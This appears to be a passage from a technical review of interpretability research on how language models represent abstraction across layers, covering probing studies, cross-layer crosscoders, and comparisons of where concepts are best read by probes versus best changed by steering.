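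Abstraction can also mean going from things to relations between them, and then to relations between relations. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) compared these levels in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3b by giving the model very short texts and training probes on each layer's vectors.

| What the probe had to determine | Example | Best layers | Relative depth |
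|---|---|---|---|
| A property of one object | whether an apple is edible | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| A relation between two | whether "church" and "organ" are related | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| An analogy between four | whether seed is to tree as egg is to chicken | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |

Some of the tests make it hard for a probe to succeed by recognising individual words. In one, the probe had to determine whether an animal would eat a food. Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so the right foods in training were wrong in the test. In the harder analogies, he swapped the last two words, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both halves still contain related words, so the probe can detect the error only by comparing them. However, the gap between relations and analogies was small, and the data included only fifty analogies.

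The first row bears on the generality version of the claim. "Is edible" covers a wide class of objects, yet it was most readable in the first quarter of the network, then became less readable before rising again near the output. If the middle layers gave the most weight to broad classes, its readability would more likely peak there. The test is indirect because it doesn't compare the class with differences between its members. The middle layers could give less weight to "edible" and even less to whatever distinguishes an apple from a pear.

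The pattern changed in Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Relations and analogies had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33 (relative depths of 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.31 to 0.41), with a marked dip between them. Both peaks were in the first half of the model. Bogdan suggests that the model may run one hierarchy for short fragments and another for the wider context, or that it may use the wider context to revise its early results. He describes both ideas as speculation.

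The two peaks were clearest in what the attention heads and MLPs add to the residual stream, so the dip between them doesn't mean that the stream itself has lost the relation. The two models also differ in more than size, because only the larger one was trained to follow instructions. Still, the double peak is evidence against a single rise and fall in every model.

In another experiment, Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the original text and read the vector at the last filler word. The probes still scored above chance, but they worked best at deeper layers. In the large model, the residual stream represented the earlier content most strongly at around layer 35. Deep layers can therefore carry a narrow fact about two objects from much earlier in the text, which fits poorly with the idea that greater depth means greater abstraction. The best layer for reading the same fact can also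 change with the position in the text.

### What it means for a feature to sit in a layer

The residual stream can carry a direction for "edible" from layer 10 to layer 20 and beyond, so the phrase "layer 10 represents edibility" can wrongly suggest that the information is in one place. A separate sparse autoencoder for each layer would find the same direction again each time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a seven-step chain of such features in an Anthropic study, which a dictionary spanning several layers could replace with one feature at the first layer.

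Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for this problem. A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder but fits one dictionary to several layers together. It first combines the vectors from all of them into a single list of feature strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, h^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

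ReLU sets negative values to zero. The crosscoder then uses this list to reconstruct every layer:

$$h^{\ell} \approx b^{\ell} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\ell}$$

Feature $i$ has the same strength $f_i$ in every layer but its own direction $d_i^{\ell}$ in each. The length of $d_i^{\ell}$ shows how much the feature contributes to the reconstruction of layer $\ell$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the penalty

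$$\sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert$$

so a feature costs more if it contributes to more layers. Two layers can share a feature even if it points in different directions in them, as long as it is active on the same text.

In a crosscoder trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model, most features were strongest in one layer and weaker on either side. The drop was sudden for some features but often gradual, and many features remained substantial across most or all of the layers. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder also did better than 18 separate autoencoders, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same result.

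The features' directions were more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted considerably, even where the feature stayed strong. A gradual rise in a feature's strength could mean that several layers build it together, or that one layer creates it and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues present all this as preliminary.

They also compared features before and after a single MLP. The new features often seemed more abstract than those that produced them. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness in general, while its inputs each responded to a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional". This is anecdotal, but it illustrates how a general feature can appear in one layer and remain in the residual stream alongside the specific ones.

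The lengths of a crosscoder's directions can give a misleading picture of persistence. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers from the middle of four models and measured how widely each feature was spread. If $s_i^{\ell}$ is feature $i$'s score in layer $\ell$, its coherence is

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell s_i^{\ell}}{\max_\ell s_i^{\ell}}$$

A feature's effective number of layers is 1 if only one layer counts and 8 if all eight count equally. In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 when the researchers scored each layer by the length of the feature's direction there. It was only about 2 when they scored each layer by how much the feature's strength changed after they blanked out that layer's input.

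Demou and colleagues conclude that ordinary crosscoders mostly fail to find features that span layers. But this doesn't prove that the features are missing from the other layers, because a crosscoder can detect a feature present in all eight layers from one or two of them, without using the rest. The reported numbers don't directly measure how many layers a feature persists through.

The same researchers built a version that links the weights for different layers and blanks out random layers during training. These changes roughly doubled the average dependence. Features that drew on about seven layers included one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded". Those that relied on one layer included detectors for digits and closing brackets. In Gemma2-2B, the number of features that a language model classified as being about meaning rose from 405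 to 3,319.

The training encourages features to spread across layers, so these numbers partly reflect the method. The contrast between concepts and surface patterns within one dictionary is more informative. It suggests that conceptual features are available across many of the middle layers. If so, it makes little sense to look for a single most abstract layer. The eight layers didn't include either end of the network, so the study can't show whether those features fade there.

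Concrete features can also persist across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares feature directions in a model's first two layers. Features that respond to a single token kept their direction better (similarity 10.7 standard deviations above chance) than features with several meanings (4.0). Persistence across layers is therefore no better a sign of abstraction than persistence across tokens.

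### Reading a layer and changing it

Most of the peaks in this section come from probes, which can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. Patching and steering test this better, but they don't necessarily work best in the layers where probe results peak.

Even within a single layer, the best direction for detecting a concept is usually a poor choice for steering. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average in each of two coordinates, but statements of the same kind have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. The standard formula for a linear probe divides each difference by its variance:

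$$w_{\text{probe}} \propto \left(\tfrac{1}{1}, \tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx (1,\ 0.11), \qquad \Delta\mu = (1, 1)$$

The probe gives little weight to the second coordinate because that coordinate is noisy. But true and false statements differ as much on it as on the first, so steering along the probe's direction leaves out almost half of the difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They steered towards truthfulness or positive sentiment and compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. They predicted that steering would favour directions closer to the difference between the averages, and it did in 59 of 60 cases, which covered ten depths, three models and two concepts. Probing also did little to identify a single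 best layer. Averaged over three concepts, a layer 44% of the way through each model scored within 0.004 of the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared layers instead of directions, using three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions, such as joy and fear, and steered the models towards the same emotions. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they measured how much steering towards joy raised the probability that a separate classifier gave to joy in the output:

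| Layers changed (counted from 0) | Increase in joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (best for the probe) | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.15 | −0.00 to 0.31 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.69 |

The researchers report that steering was about 26 times as effective in the right layers, but this figure compares one layer with four. Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 is fairer and gives a factor of about seven, but both intervals include zero. Layer 27 is also the last, so no later layer can process the change.

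Across the three models, the best layer for steering was at a relative depth of 0.48 to 0.74, while the best layer for the probe ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. In one model, the probe's best layer came before steering's. Wang and colleagues call the steering band an "architectural invariant", which is premature after three models. Steering is also biased against late layers, because few layers remain to turn a change made there into different text.

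The probe result is a more serious problem for the invariance version. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe trained on sounds or images and tested on text transferred best at layer 27, whereas the invariance version predicts a peak in the middle. But the test covered only five emotions and 375 samples. It also measured how well one probe transfers, which could improve even as the vectors as a whole became less alike.

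A model may still use what a layer represents even if steering at that layer alone fails. In *Stories in Space* (2026), probes performed close to their best at layer 9, but steering with their weights at only that layer didn't change the model's behaviour. The effect appeared at layer 9 and faded within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made it last to the output.

The gap between reading and steering may also depend on training. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models that share an architecture but have different training objectives. Diffusion language models fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. One model was easiest to probe at layer 8 and easiest to steer at layers 5 to 7. In the other, steering worked better at layers 8 to 10, with a swing of 91 percentage points compared with 39 at layers 5 to 7.

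Different methods of reading a layer also give different results. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small nonlinear classifier identified the answer to sequence prompts with 91% accuracy at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The logit lens didn't reach 60% until layer 20. The paper attributes the gap to nonlinear encoding, but the classifier was also trained, while the logit lens is not. The tuned lens, which is also trained, found the answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, so nonlinearity probably explains only part of the gap.

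Patching gives yet another depth, which depends on the position patched. In Li and Webb's model, patching located the role at the third word in layer 1, while probes at the last position switched from decoding the role to decoding the answer in layers 5 and 6. Both results can hold because the model computes the rule at one position and applies it at another. Once attention had copied the rule from the third word, patching that word would no longer change the answer, even if a probe could still decode the rule there, as with the input month in the calendar task. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers and got a different ranking, in which the first layer matters most.

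A direct test would apply all three methods to the same concept, at the same position, in every layer of one model. For the invariance version, the concept could be "raven" in an English sentence and "corbeau" in its French translation. If a probe trained on English worked on French throughout the second half of the layers, but English vectors could replace French ones only around the middle, the model would be keeping the shared information but using it differently. If the probe's accuracy and the success of the replacements declined together, the late layers would be losing the shared form.
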